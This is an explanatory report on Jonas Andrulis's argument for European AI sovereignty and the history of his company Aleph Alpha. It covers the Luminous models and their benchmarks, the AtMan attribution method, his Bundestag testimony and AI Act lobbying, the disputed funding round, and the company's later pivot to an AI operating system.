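# Jonas Andrulis's case for European AI independence from US companies

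## Andrulis, Aleph Alpha and the first calls for a European alternative, 2019 to early 2023

Jonas Andrulis is a German engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 and led it until 2025. He argued that Europe needs its own AI models and computing infrastructure, or its companies and governments will depend on OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. This goal is usually called AI sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state or company to choose, run and control the AI it relies on without another party being able to withdraw or dictate it. People disagree about what AI sovereignty requires, and Andrulis did not always use the term in the same sense.

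Andrulis studied industrial engineering at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote a thesis on Bayesian networks (a method of reasoning with probabilities) and then worked as a consultant, according to the biography printed with *Now we can't let ourselves be left behind* (2022), an interview by the Munich start-up centre UnternehmerTUM. He founded two software companies, the first for logistics planning and the second for how people train and check deep-learning systems. The second was probably Pallas Ludens, which Tech Europe's conference biography *Jonas Andrulis* places just before his move to Apple. He spent three years at Apple as an engineering manager for AI research, first in the Special Projects Group and later on the voice assistant Siri.

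According to the company blog of the IT services firm adesso, Andrulis followed progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on almost any intellectual task, while he worked at Apple, and was astonished that nobody in Europe had set out to build it. DeepMind had in fact been trying in London since 2010, though Google's ownership of it since 2014 lends his point some support. Andrulis resigned from Apple and started Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach. Lüber (2024) explains in *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* that they chose Heidelberg over Berlin or Munich because it is close to Karlsruhe and to other universities that train AI researchers.

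### Foundation models, and who holds the switch

Aleph Alpha set out to build a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different applications. The best-known example at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in May 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a foundation model that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Before this, a company that wanted to sort its letters or search its contracts would usually train a small model for that one job on its own data. A single general model can do both jobs, and thousands of others. The worry about dependence arises because a great many businesses then rely on whoever owns that model.

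Few organisations can make one, because training takes so much compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A model consists of parameters, numbers that the training process adjusts step by step until the predictions improve. Text enters training as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token:

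operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Aleph Alpha's largest released model of this period had 70 billion parameters, and the company trained it on about 588 billion tokens. By the rule, training it took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of those years, has a top speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need about sixty years. Several hundred chips in parallel can finish in weeks, but a developer must buy or rent them, connect them and pay for failed runs.

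A model's owner can supply it in different ways, and much of the later dispute concerns these differences. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers. The customer sends text over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API), and gets text back. The supplier can raise the price, change the model or switch it off. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in this form. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run a copy, which nobody can take back. On-premises software runs on hardware that the customer controls. An open-weight model can run this way, and so can a proprietary one if its owner agrees to install it.

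A customer who uses a hosted model from Heidelberg depends on the supplier just as much as one who uses a hosted model from San Francisco. The supplier's nationality changes which law binds it and where the data goes. That may be most of what some customers, such as a ministry, want, but it does less for a company that fears losing the service altogether.

### What the company built

Investors backed the idea early, though with little money by the field's standards. Aleph Alpha raised €5.3 million in a seed round in November 2020. EU-Startups' *Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha raises €5.3 million* (2021) described the company's first goal as a German GPT-3 for high-security environments. In July 2021 the venture capital firms Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners led a second round of €23 million, bringing the total to €28.3 million, as the company announced in UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures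 €23 Million Series A funding* (2021).

Aleph Alpha's product was a family of language models called Luminous. The first came out in April 2022, and Luminous-supreme, the largest of the first three, followed in August. The smaller two, Luminous-base and Luminous-extended, had 13 and 30 billion parameters. The company trained all three on text in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and customers used them through an API. A fourth model, Luminous-World, with 300 billion parameters, was still in testing in February 2023.

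Aleph Alpha aimed Luminous at companies and public administrations rather than building a chatbot for the public. Their confidential data and legal duties gave these customers the most obvious reasons to care where a model runs. The company's showpiece was Lumi, an assistant for residents of Heidelberg that went live in October 2022. Earlier municipal chatbots played back prepared answers. According to the company's press release, Aleph Alpha's *Luminous* (2023), Lumi could respond to questions that nobody had programmed, drew only on data the city had provided and gave a source for each statement.

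The company also wanted its own machines. In September 2022 it opened alpha ONE, a computing cluster intended mainly for federal, state and local government projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI competitor Aleph Alpha launches Europe's fastest commercial AI data center* lists 512 Nvidia A100 chips in 64 servers. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of that size could train Luminous-supreme in about six weeks. Training a 300-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take more than six months, without allowing any time for mistakes or customers' work. TOP500's *Aleph Alpha*, an entry in the twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, ranks the machine 72nd in the world in June 2022. It fell to 88th a year later and 181st by June 2025 as others bought newer machines.

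Aleph Alpha's *Alpha ONE opens* (2022) described the cluster as combining "European AI software and hardware from a single source". The software was European, but the hardware came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with processors from AMD and AI chips from Nvidia, all of them American companies. Aleph Alpha therefore still depended on US companies, but for hardware rather than AI software. This dependence was less immediate, since chips already installed in Germany would keep working if their maker decided to stop supplying them, while a hosted model might not. But Aleph Alpha would eventually need new chips, and no European company made competitive ones.

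### The comparison with GPT-3

In February 2023 Aleph Alpha published *Luminous Performance Benchmarks*, its evidence that a small European team could keep up. The design was sensible. The company used a public testing package from EleutherAI, an open research collective, and ran OpenAI's original GPT-3 model, "davinci", through the same setup as its own models. For OPT, a model from Meta, and BLOOM, from the international BigScience project, it used results others had produced with the same package.

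Most of the tests were multiple choice. The software took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability and counted how often it was correct. A few question-answering tests required the model's output to match a reference answer exactly. The core set had 16 tasks, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and an extended set added 12 more.

| Model | Parameters | Average score, 16 tasks (%) | Average score, 28 tasks (%) |
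|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous-base | 13 billion | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| Luminous-extended | 30 billion | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| Luminous-supreme | 70 billion | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 52.2 | no result |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 49.3 | no result |

Luminous-supreme and GPT-3 scored about the same. On the sixteen core tasks, GPT-3 was 0.3 points ahead on average, although Luminous-supreme won nine of them. Luminous-supreme led by 0.6 points on the extended set, but only because of one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where it scored 65.4 and GPT-3 scored 39.5. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so GPT-3's result looks more like a quirk of the test format than a measure of what it understood. Without that task, GPT-3 is slightly ahead. Aleph Alpha's press page, *Get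 in touch with our Press Team*, lists the result under "First European LLM to beat GPT-3", but the February press release's description, "on par", fits the scores better.

The release also claimed "twice the efficiency", since Luminous-supreme had less than half of GPT-3's parameters. That is true of running the model, where fewer parameters mean less computation for each answer, but not of training it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and Aleph Alpha used nearly twice as many, so by the same rule of thumb its training run took about four fifths as much compute as GPT-3's.

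The larger problem was the age of the model used for comparison. The Decoder's *A German AI startup just might have a GPT-4 competitor this year* welcomed the result but pointed out that this version of GPT-3 was more than two years old. OpenAI had since released improved versions trained with human feedback, including the one on which ChatGPT was based. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model presented in April 2022, beat the original GPT-3 on almost every benchmark. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had reached a similar level to GPT-3 a year and a half before Aleph Alpha. Andrulis said in the press release that his team was "playing in the Champions League", but its scores were at the level of the leading models of 2020.

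Still, a company with €28 million had reproduced what had recently been the most famous language model in the world. The Decoder called the company's model the first European one at that level. But BLOOM's makers had trained their model on a French public supercomputer and published the weights in 2022, so a European firm that wanted independence from OpenAI could already download a model and run it on-premises, though BLOOM scored four points lower on the core tasks.

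### The early case for independence

Aleph Alpha's investors were talking about sovereignty before Andrulis himself said much about it. The January 2021 funding announcement promised AI "Made in Europe" and warned that Europe could lose touch with the world's technology leaders, as it had in cloud computing. Two investors spoke of sovereignty in it, while Andrulis's quoted remark was about hiring the best talent. By July he was using the word too, and said the new money would "secure the digital sovereignty" of public and private partners. The July announcement also included a complaint about monopolies and a promise to build computing infrastructure inside the EU.

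In the UnternehmerTUM interview of May 2022, Andrulis argued that knowledge of the new models was concentrating in the United States and China at the start of a new industrial revolution, and that Germany and Europe might "merely become customers". A paper profiling the company from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, also draws the comparison with the industrial revolution of the nineteenth century. Andrulis defined technological sovereignty as the ability to determine one's own future, and divided it into two parts.

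One was about values. American companies adjust their models to fit the ideas that prevail in America, and although Europeans often agree with those ideas, Andrulis wanted "the option to act myself". This claim is modest and hard to dispute, but it does not by itself require a European company to train a model from scratch, because a developer can change how an open-weight model behaves by training it further.

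His other reason was economic, and he put more weight on it. He argued that if Europe only buys AI, it gives up a large share of the value AI creates, and that without that value it will have little say in the social and cultural consequences. This argument depends on a premise he did not defend in the interview, that much of the profit goes to whoever builds the model rather than to the firms that apply it. If the profit lies mainly in applications, Europe could do quite well as a customer. Aleph Alpha itself bet on applications in 2024, when it centred its business on software that works with anyone's models (Fortune, 2024).

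Andrulis blamed Europe's lag more on a lack of ambition than on a lack of ability. He said its universities were world-class, but the best graduates left for American companies, partly for the Californian sun but also for the big projects. European investors, companies and politicians had pursued smaller, shorter-term improvements. He argued that a company like his would give these graduates a reason to stay. This was also his company's recruiting pitch, though the diagnosis could still be right.

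The German AI Association had also been calling for European models and the infrastructure to train them. Those calls led to the LEAM project, which produced the feasibility study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023). LEAM proposed a shared facility where a specialist team would train large models and make them available to others, and it counted Aleph Alpha among the existing efforts it would work with. Andrulis was pursuing much the same goal through a single private company, which could move faster but had to find customers.

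The fear that a foreign supplier might cut Europe off is almost absent from these early statements. Klaus Hommels, an investor at Lakestar, came closest to expressing it when he said in 2021 that Europe had to "secure access" to the technology. Andrulis talked about values, data and who would earn the money.

Andrulis made the commercial case most bluntly in February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release, in an interview with Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. In *Aleph Alpha believes Europe can compete with OpenAI*, he said that many strong enterprises and phenomenal people "don't want to be dependent on Microsoft or Google", and that Europe should stop fighting "the battles of the past" and win those of the future. The article compared OpenAI's $11 billion in funding with Aleph Alpha's $31.1 million, a ratio of about 350 to one. It also said Aleph Alpha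 had the larger model, as did *Meet Europe's biggest competitor to OpenAI* (Bailey, 2023), which introduced Andrulis's appearance on the Sifted podcast. That model, Luminous-World, was not yet available to customers.

Andrulis's claim to Sifted about demand was plausible, since banks, ministries and manufacturers do dislike having a single foreign supplier. But that dislike does not show how much they would pay to avoid dependence, or how much worse a model they would accept, and he gave no figures on either. BeBeez's *It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia* (2024) returned to the quotation twenty months later, after Aleph Alpha had changed course. For a hearing in May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee asked Andrulis how Germany could avoid complete dependence on foreign models, and he replied in writing in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*.

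## The full argument, as put to the German parliament and the press in 2023

Andrulis took part by video in the digital committee's hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. The conservative CDU/CSU group, then in opposition, had proposed him as an expert, according to the witness list of the Bundestag (2023). His written statement went well beyond what he had told UnternehmerTUM and Sifted.

In its question to Andrulis, the committee assumed that nearly three quarters of the large foundation models came from the United States and another 15% from China. Andrulis attributed this to the technology giants that had grown up in America with the internet, social media and mobile phones. They could direct huge amounts of money and talent to the next technology, he argued, and now controlled the leading AI teams. As in 2022, he saw AI as the start of a new industrial revolution. He wrote that only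 his company supplied models of comparable size in Europe. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, reminded the committee of BLOOM, though that model came from a research project rather than a company with customers.

Andrulis expected AI to carry out whole work processes soon and to operate ordinary software, handling everything that people see and enter on a screen. Germany and Europe owe their strength in trade to highly qualified knowledge workers, so he saw a direct threat to much of what they earn. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he told the committee the danger was that other economies would use AI faster and better, until Germany was no longer a good option for its customers. He did not expect mass unemployment.

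That part of the argument concerns how quickly Europe uses AI, and it would apply equally if every model were American. Taken alone, it is even a reason to buy the best American model at once. To make the case for European suppliers, Andrulis said that European companies and authorities that adopted AI with them would protect their operational independence, put European values into practice in the systems and keep value creation in Europe.

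In msg's *the quest for sovereignty* (2023), an interview published by a German IT company, he divided sovereignty slightly differently, into four kinds. Data sovereignty means that nobody learns or profits from data without its owner's consent. Operational sovereignty means that an organisation can run its own processes, and he thought many had already lost some of it by moving to the cloud. Algorithmic sovereignty concerns who decides how a system behaves, and sovereignty in value creation concerns who gets the money. A year earlier he had spoken only of values and value creation. The two kinds he added, data and operational sovereignty, are also the easiest to secure through technical arrangements.

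### Responsibility, and tracing an answer

Andrulis based his argument for control on responsibility. He wrote that deep-learning models, like people, are never fully predictable. A company that uses one for something important must still answer for the result. He thought nobody could expect a company to use a system responsibly if it could not trace how the result came about or run the system reliably on its own infrastructure. He told the committee that American suppliers were forcing customers into the cloud and no longer explained how their models worked.

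He also said that Aleph Alpha was the first company to make results traceable. The method behind this claim was AtMan, short for attention manipulation, which Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues described in *AtMan* (2023). Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's other founder, was one of the paper's lead authors.

A language model of the usual kind computes attention scores, which determine how much it draws on each token of the input. AtMan picks one token and multiplies its scores by 0.1 throughout the model, so that the token has much less influence. It then checks how far this changes the model's prediction:

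influence of a token = error with the token suppressed − error with the input unchanged

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so a less likely answer has a larger error. The paper's example is the unfinished sentence "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the answer to explain. With the input unchanged, the error is 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. When AtMan suppresses "burgers", the error rises to 14.2, and the probability falls below one in a million. The influence of "burgers" is the difference between the two errors, about 12.5. After repeating this for every other word, the program can highlight "burgers" as the main reason for "fries".

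Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph. It was only slightly more accurate than the best rival at finding the right passage, with an average precision of 73.7% against 72.7%, but it used less memory. The rival methods work backwards through the model and need about twice as much memory, which makes them hard to use on large models in daily operation. AtMan is slower, however, because it has to run the model again for each token it tests.

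AtMan is useful to a clerk who wants to know which clause of a contract an answer rests on. But it does less than Andrulis implied when he told the committee that people must be able to see where the knowledge comes from. It analyzes only the input, so it cannot find the source of an answer based on what the model learned in training. A highlighted passage also does not prove that the answer is correct.

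AtMan also needs access to the attention scores inside the model, which customers of a hosted model normally lack. That supports Andrulis's complaint about closed services. But the researchers ran their language tests on GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, and published their code. A bank could have applied the method to a model from anywhere if it had the weights.

### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, usually comes up in German debates about data and American suppliers. With a warrant or a similar order, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it holds or controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The Bundestag's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste (2024), confirmed that US law can in principle require cloud providers to hand over German customers' data. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's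 data protection authorities, also saw a risk where foreign authorities can access personal data processed in Europe.

A cloud provider that locked itself out of its customers' data would risk heavy fines or criminal consequences, according to a legal opinion reported in heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. The same article cites lawyers who think companies can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully.

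Andrulis did not cite the CLOUD Act in his statement, at the hearing or in the msg interview, although it would have given his point about data sovereignty a firm legal basis. The law applies to whoever holds the data, so it would not have been an argument for European models as such. A German authority that runs an American open-weight model on its own machines gives the model's developer no data to hand over, whereas running a German model in Amazon's cloud leaves data with an American company.

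### Seven hundred to one

Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then. Andrulis said OpenAI had 20 billion, without naming a currency or a source. That is about 714 times as much if he meant euros, or about 660 times if he meant dollars, and he fairly rounded it to three orders of magnitude. Sifted's figures from February had given a ratio of about 350, so his estimate was on the high side, but either ratio supports his point. He added that OpenAI might soon receive ten times as much again, which would have raised the ratio to about 7,000.

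Andrulis wanted leading companies in every industry and public authorities to adopt AI quickly, and did not propose matching these sums. He said Europe also needed strong commercial firms that could offer the best researchers a stable and attractive place to work. He thought partnerships between the state and business could help in some areas but could not compete with the American companies on their own. He also asked for simpler procedures, because small firms struggle with the rules for working with government.

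Others at the hearing discussed spending public money more directly. The German AI Association wanted €300 million for computing infrastructure. Its chairman, Rasmus Rothe, called that a good start, and the informatics professor Doris Weßels called it a drop in the ocean. The sum was more than ten times what Aleph Alpha had ever raised, and 1.5% of Andrulis's figure for OpenAI.

The best part of Andrulis's answer was that Europe needed a structure to keep it sovereign through successive generations of models. A sovereign alternative to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that spring, would not be enough, he argued, because OpenAI was already working on GPT-5. But such a structure needs a steady income, and the only source he identified was European customers choosing European suppliers, which were competing for contracts against companies with hundreds of times as much money.

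### Would the AI Act deepen dependence?

Andrulis spent much of his statement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was still a draft. Members of the European Parliament had just added Article 28b, which set out duties for developers of foundation models. Hacker (2023) went through the article clause by clause in *Stellungnahme*. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts. They would have to check their training data for bias and keep the model safe and interpretable throughout its life. For generative models, they would also have to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on.

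Andrulis asked how a small company was supposed to comply with the future rules. It would have to own or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection and health, at a cost nobody could foresee. He said many of the terms were vague, and years might pass before the European Court of Justice settled them. Customers were already raising the rules in contract negotiations. He was not surprised that rich foreign corporations were calling for strict regulation, since they had large legal teams that start-ups lacked.

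The economics behind this are sound. If compliance costs every developer €2 million, that is 7% of everything Aleph Alpha had raised and 0.01% of 20 billion. Hacker also feared that the rules would leave the market to Google and Microsoft. But the strength of the objection depends on the real cost, and when a member of parliament asked Andrulis or Rothe for a figure, Rothe replied that nobody knew yet. Andrulis had told the committee earlier that Europe must not give up half of its innovative power to compliance and documentation, but he offered no calculation to support that figure.

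He also compared foundation models to computers, whose makers are not responsible for every nasty letter someone types. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a better comparison, likening a foundation model to clay. If the clay is poisonous, so is every vase made from it, and the potter cannot fix that. Bias in the training data is this kind of defect, and the developer is the one who can examine the data. Hacker took a middle position, proposing minimum standards for all models and leaving the rest of the risk management to the companies that use them for a particular purpose.

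Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University tested whether developers could meet the duties. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, they picked 12 of the draft's 22 requirements and used public information to give ten developers up to four points on each. BLOOM came first with 36 points out of 48, and Aleph Alpha came last with 5, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible and often cheap compared with building the model.

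The test does not refute Andrulis on cost, because it favours projects that publish everything and left out some of the hardest requirements. It does show that a lack of money was not the main obstacle to disclosure, since the well-funded American company Anthropic scored only 7. The test result is also awkward for his argument that suppliers should be open about their methods so that users can take responsibility for the results. He objected to a duty to provide extensive technical documentation and clear instructions, which would have given users some of that openness.

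### The dispute of late 2023

Aleph Alpha entered the Bundestag's lobby register on 17 August 2023, with Andrulis as its representative (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). That month he attended the German cabinet's retreat at Meseberg. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. It also reported that the company, in its lobby papers, asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models.

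Germany, France and Italy took up much the same position in November. On the 18th, they circulated a paper calling for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the change to pressure from national AI companies. The meetings and the matching demands are well documented, but Andrulis's own influence is harder to determine because the French start-up Mistral and other European companies were lobbying for the same thing.

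The three governments' proposal would also have helped American companies. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that it would have put the ChatGPT app under the law's stricter rules for high-risk uses but left GPT-4, the model it runs on, to self-regulation. Andrulis had argued that duties on models would entrench the American giants, but the proposal would have spared them those duties too.

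The compromise of December 2023 kept duties on models but varied them by scale. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training Luminous-supreme had taken about a fortieth of that number of operations. The law therefore met much of Andrulis's complaint about small companies. He called the final version "fine", according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and "not horrible", according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*.

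### Does control require a European developer?

Andrulis's four kinds of sovereignty make it possible to compare his preferred solution with the alternatives.

| Kind of sovereignty | Hosted American model | American open-weight model on the user's own machines | European model in an American cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier holds the data, and US authorities can demand it | The data stays with the user | The cloud company holds the data, and US authorities can demand it |
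| Operational | The supplier can switch the model off | The copy keeps running | The cloud company can withdraw the machines |
| Algorithmic | The supplier decides how the model behaves | The user can retrain it but inherits the original training | The European developer decides |
| Value creation | Fees go to the United States | The user pays the developer no fee | The developer earns in Europe, the cloud company in the United States |

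Sovereignty over data and operations depends on where the model runs and who controls the machines. Having a European developer matters more for algorithmic sovereignty, because retraining does not remove everything that went into the original model, and it matters most for earning money from models. Andrulis's argument about responsible use therefore supports on-premises software from any developer, while his case for a European company rests mainly on economics.

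Natali Helberger, a law professor from Amsterdam, raised another way to reduce dependence, through contracts and regulation. She asked the committee whether suppliers should be free to end a service without notice once whole companies relied on it. A US order against two Anthropic models made the question urgent in 2026. A European law could restrain a supplier's own decisions, but it could hardly stop the supplier's government from giving such an order.

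Andrulis had a commercial interest in telling parliament that Europe needed European suppliers, because his company, Aleph Alpha, sold European models that customers could run on-premises. When the company announced its next funding round that November, he said that where sovereignty is at risk, "we will remain the best option".

He knew that open models were a rival. He predicted more and better ones in his statement, though he told the committee that American companies no longer published theirs. But Meta had given researchers access to its LLaMA models in February, and in July it released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. His point about time was his best reply, because a downloaded model does not improve by itself and its users have no say in whether Meta publishes the next one.

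## The money, the retreat from the model race and a new meaning of sovereignty, late 2023 to 2025

Andrulis's argument called for a European company that could pay for successive generations of models. His own company seemed to have become one on 6 November 2023, when Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than $500 million from existing investors and seven new ones. The Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), Bosch Ventures and the Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland, led the round, joined by the software company SAP. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, stood beside Andrulis at the announcement. Aleph Alpha had about 60 employees at the time. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover, with the message that all of Europe should hope for his success. *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen,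 2024) reports that Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, recalled wondering whether the cover was a joke.

### What the $500 million consisted of

In its announcement, the company mentioned research money and "preconsumption licenses", meaning software that investors had agreed to buy in advance, but gave no amounts. In June 2024 the journalist Thomas Knüwer, citing a source with access to the term sheet, reported that investors had paid about $100 million for roughly 20% of the shares. The business magazine Capital then obtained the unpublished 2023 annual report, which put the new capital at less than €110 million, and a presentation in which Aleph Alpha had asked investors for only $100 million. Capital's investigation is available in English as Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*.

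That July the company gave the start-up magazine Gründerszene a breakdown of the investment package, which also appears in The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024). The package consisted of €110 million in equity, €300 million in research funding and €60 million in order commitments. The total of €470 million was worth slightly more than $500 million when the parties signed.

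Aleph Alpha could spend only the equity as it liked. The orders were future revenue for work the company had to do. The research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, averaging about €30 million a year. It went to Aleph Alpha Research, a separate company that the non-profit Ipai Foundation owns and that Andrulis's co-founder Samuel Weinbach helped to run. Aleph Alpha held an exclusive licence to sell the results, but Capital noted that the partners planned to publish their joint findings, so other firms could also benefit.

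The tech analyst Philipp Klöckner called the announcement "a big PR stunt". He thought the organisers had wanted to prove that Germany could finance huge AI projects and had proved the opposite. Andrulis had told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in early 2024 that all the money would flow and that nobody had inflated the sum, for instance with computing power. When Capital asked about the discrepancy, a spokesperson pointed to two older newspaper articles. One of them, in the Financial Times, had reported at the time of the round that only a quarter of the money was equity.

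So the company had not completely hidden how the package was structured. Andrulis was also right that the sum included no computing credits, which OpenAI and Anthropic did accept from their backers. But a customer's promise to buy software is not an investment in the usual sense, and the headline figure was more than four times the equity. In May 2023 Andrulis had put OpenAI's funding at 20 billion, some 700 times his own. That ratio fell to about 40 to one counting the whole package, or about 145 to one counting only the equity.

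Aleph Alpha also sold little in 2023. It took in less than €1 million, against a target of between €5.5 million and €5.9 million, depending on the report, and lost €18.9 million. Andrulis told the Sifted Summit in October 2024 that he considered 2023 "almost pre-revenue" because he had spent the year raising money and had no multi-year contracts yet, according to BeBeez. That is a fair excuse for a young company, but such low sales weaken his February 2023 claim that strong enterprises were looking for an alternative to Microsoft and Google.

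### The case against Aleph Alpha's chances

Critics made several different arguments, and lack of money was only one of them.

Journalists at Zeit, Tagesspiegel and Golem tested Luminous in its public trial environment in late 2023 and got hostile statements about Muslims and women, according to the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama. *Heidelberg AI sees gays as “perpetrators”* (2023) recounts that Golem entered an unfinished sentence about why Hitler had had positive effects, and the model completed it by praising him for bringing the Germans together. The test reveals little about any leaning in the model, because a language model continues a text in the direction it has started, and Golem's sentence already assumed that Hitler had had positive effects. It does suggest that Aleph Alpha had done too little to stop such completions, a year after ChatGPT had accustomed the public to models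 that usually refuse them.

The company adjusted its filters and replied that it served businesses and public bodies rather than the general public. This was a weak answer from a company that had promised AI with European values, because civil servants need a well-behaved model as much as anyone. Mimikama also noticed that the company's website now used the term "sovereign AI" in place of "European values".

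Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, went much further and wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model, or was perhaps another supplier's model under a new name. His only evidence was that there was no public copy and the documentation had disappeared, and the journalists had plainly used something that worked.

Others thought Aleph Alpha had chosen too small a market. Two people who had worked there told Bergen that Andrulis focused on German companies and agencies although colleagues wanted to expand abroad. In 2024 Germany still accounted for 90 to 95% of the business. The market research firm IDC expected German-speaking countries to spend $330 billion on computing and software by 2026, less than a third of the European total. Andrulis replied that expansion was on the company's road map, but added, "we cannot disappoint our German partners".

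Aleph Alpha's annual sales of about €20 million were far below what even the German market could support, so market size cannot explain its slow start. Market size matters much more for funding large models, because training costs the same however many customers a model has, and an American rival could spread that cost over buyers across the world.

The company had also turned down financing from the American chipmaker Intel, according to people who knew of the plans. Andrulis would not discuss the offer, but said he had preferred investors who did not require him to buy computing resources from them. This fitted his argument for independence, although it meant doing without a wealthy backer. Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months at Aleph Alpha as a vice president, blamed German businesses for being slow to decide and afraid of failure. People close to Aleph Alpha said it was slow too. Andrulis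 conceded that "as a founder" he naturally wanted to move faster, but maintained that his business model was ahead of his rivals'.

Mistral raised €385 million a month after Aleph Alpha's announcement, reached a valuation of $6 billion in June 2024 and kept releasing models, while Luminous received no notable updates. Mistral's rise weakens the claim that no European start-up could attract serious money for models. Andrulis replied that Mistral might come to regret raising so much. Its investors held liquidation preferences, which entitle them to get their money back from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. With a billion of these ahead of them, he said, the founders would face "a pretty steep uphill battle". A year later Mistral's valuation was almost €12 billion and Aleph Alpha's about half a billion, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Mistral by then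 had far more money to spend on models, though its high valuation does not prove that they earned back their cost.

### An operating system instead of a model race

At the end of August 2024 Aleph Alpha presented PhariaAI, which it described as an operating system for generative AI. An organisation connects a language model of its choice, from Aleph Alpha or a competitor, and its employees can then search files, summarise documents or draft letters in one interface. In the version for the state government of Baden-Württemberg, one part ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on Mistral's. Aleph Alpha would still develop models, but it no longer tried to outperform OpenAI or Meta with them.

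"The world changed," Andrulis told Bergen. He said having a European LLM was "not sufficient as a business model" and did not justify the investment. At the Sifted Summit a month later, he said companies like Google and Microsoft do not need to earn a return on their language models themselves, because they use them to strengthen their existing businesses. Microsoft can recover the cost of a model by selling more cloud services and office software. A start-up with nothing else to sell has to recover it from the model, while competing with free open-weight models and with firms that may be willing to lose money on their own.

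The explanation is persuasive, but it weakens his earlier case. In 2022 and 2023 Andrulis had said that Europe must build models to keep its share of the value AI creates. If models are a poor business even for a company with wealthy backers, Europe gives up less profit by buying them than he had claimed. A government might still want a European model for reasons of security or culture, but it would have to fund it as a public expense, like a road or an army. The largest part of the 2023 round was already a grant from a foundation rather than an investment.

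Several observers approved of the change. Adrian Locher, a partner at the Berlin venture capital firm Merantix, told Bergen that applications for particular industries could flourish in Europe and that Aleph Alpha did not have to be the continent's OpenAI. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor quoted in Lüber's *AI from Germany* (2025), thought Germany and Europe were turning models into usable applications more consistently than others. Lüber also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in January 2025 after using far fewer resources than its American rivals. DeepSeek can be cited against the retreat, because cheaper training makes it easier for a European company to keep competing, or in favour of it, because a good free model leaves that company less to sell.

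Deutsche Bank (2024) invested in November, after the change, and gave as a reason Aleph Alpha's "sovereign and explainable AI", which it expected to suit a highly regulated industry. Aleph Alpha's sales had also begun to grow, as its later group accounts, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, confirm. According to Bergen, the targets in the table for 2024 and 2025 are the ones the company gave investors.

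| Year | Revenue target | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €5.5 to 5.9 million | under €1 million | €18.9 million |
| 2024 | €20 million | €31.0 million | €2.1 million |
| 2025 | €70 million | €41.5 million | €34.1 million |

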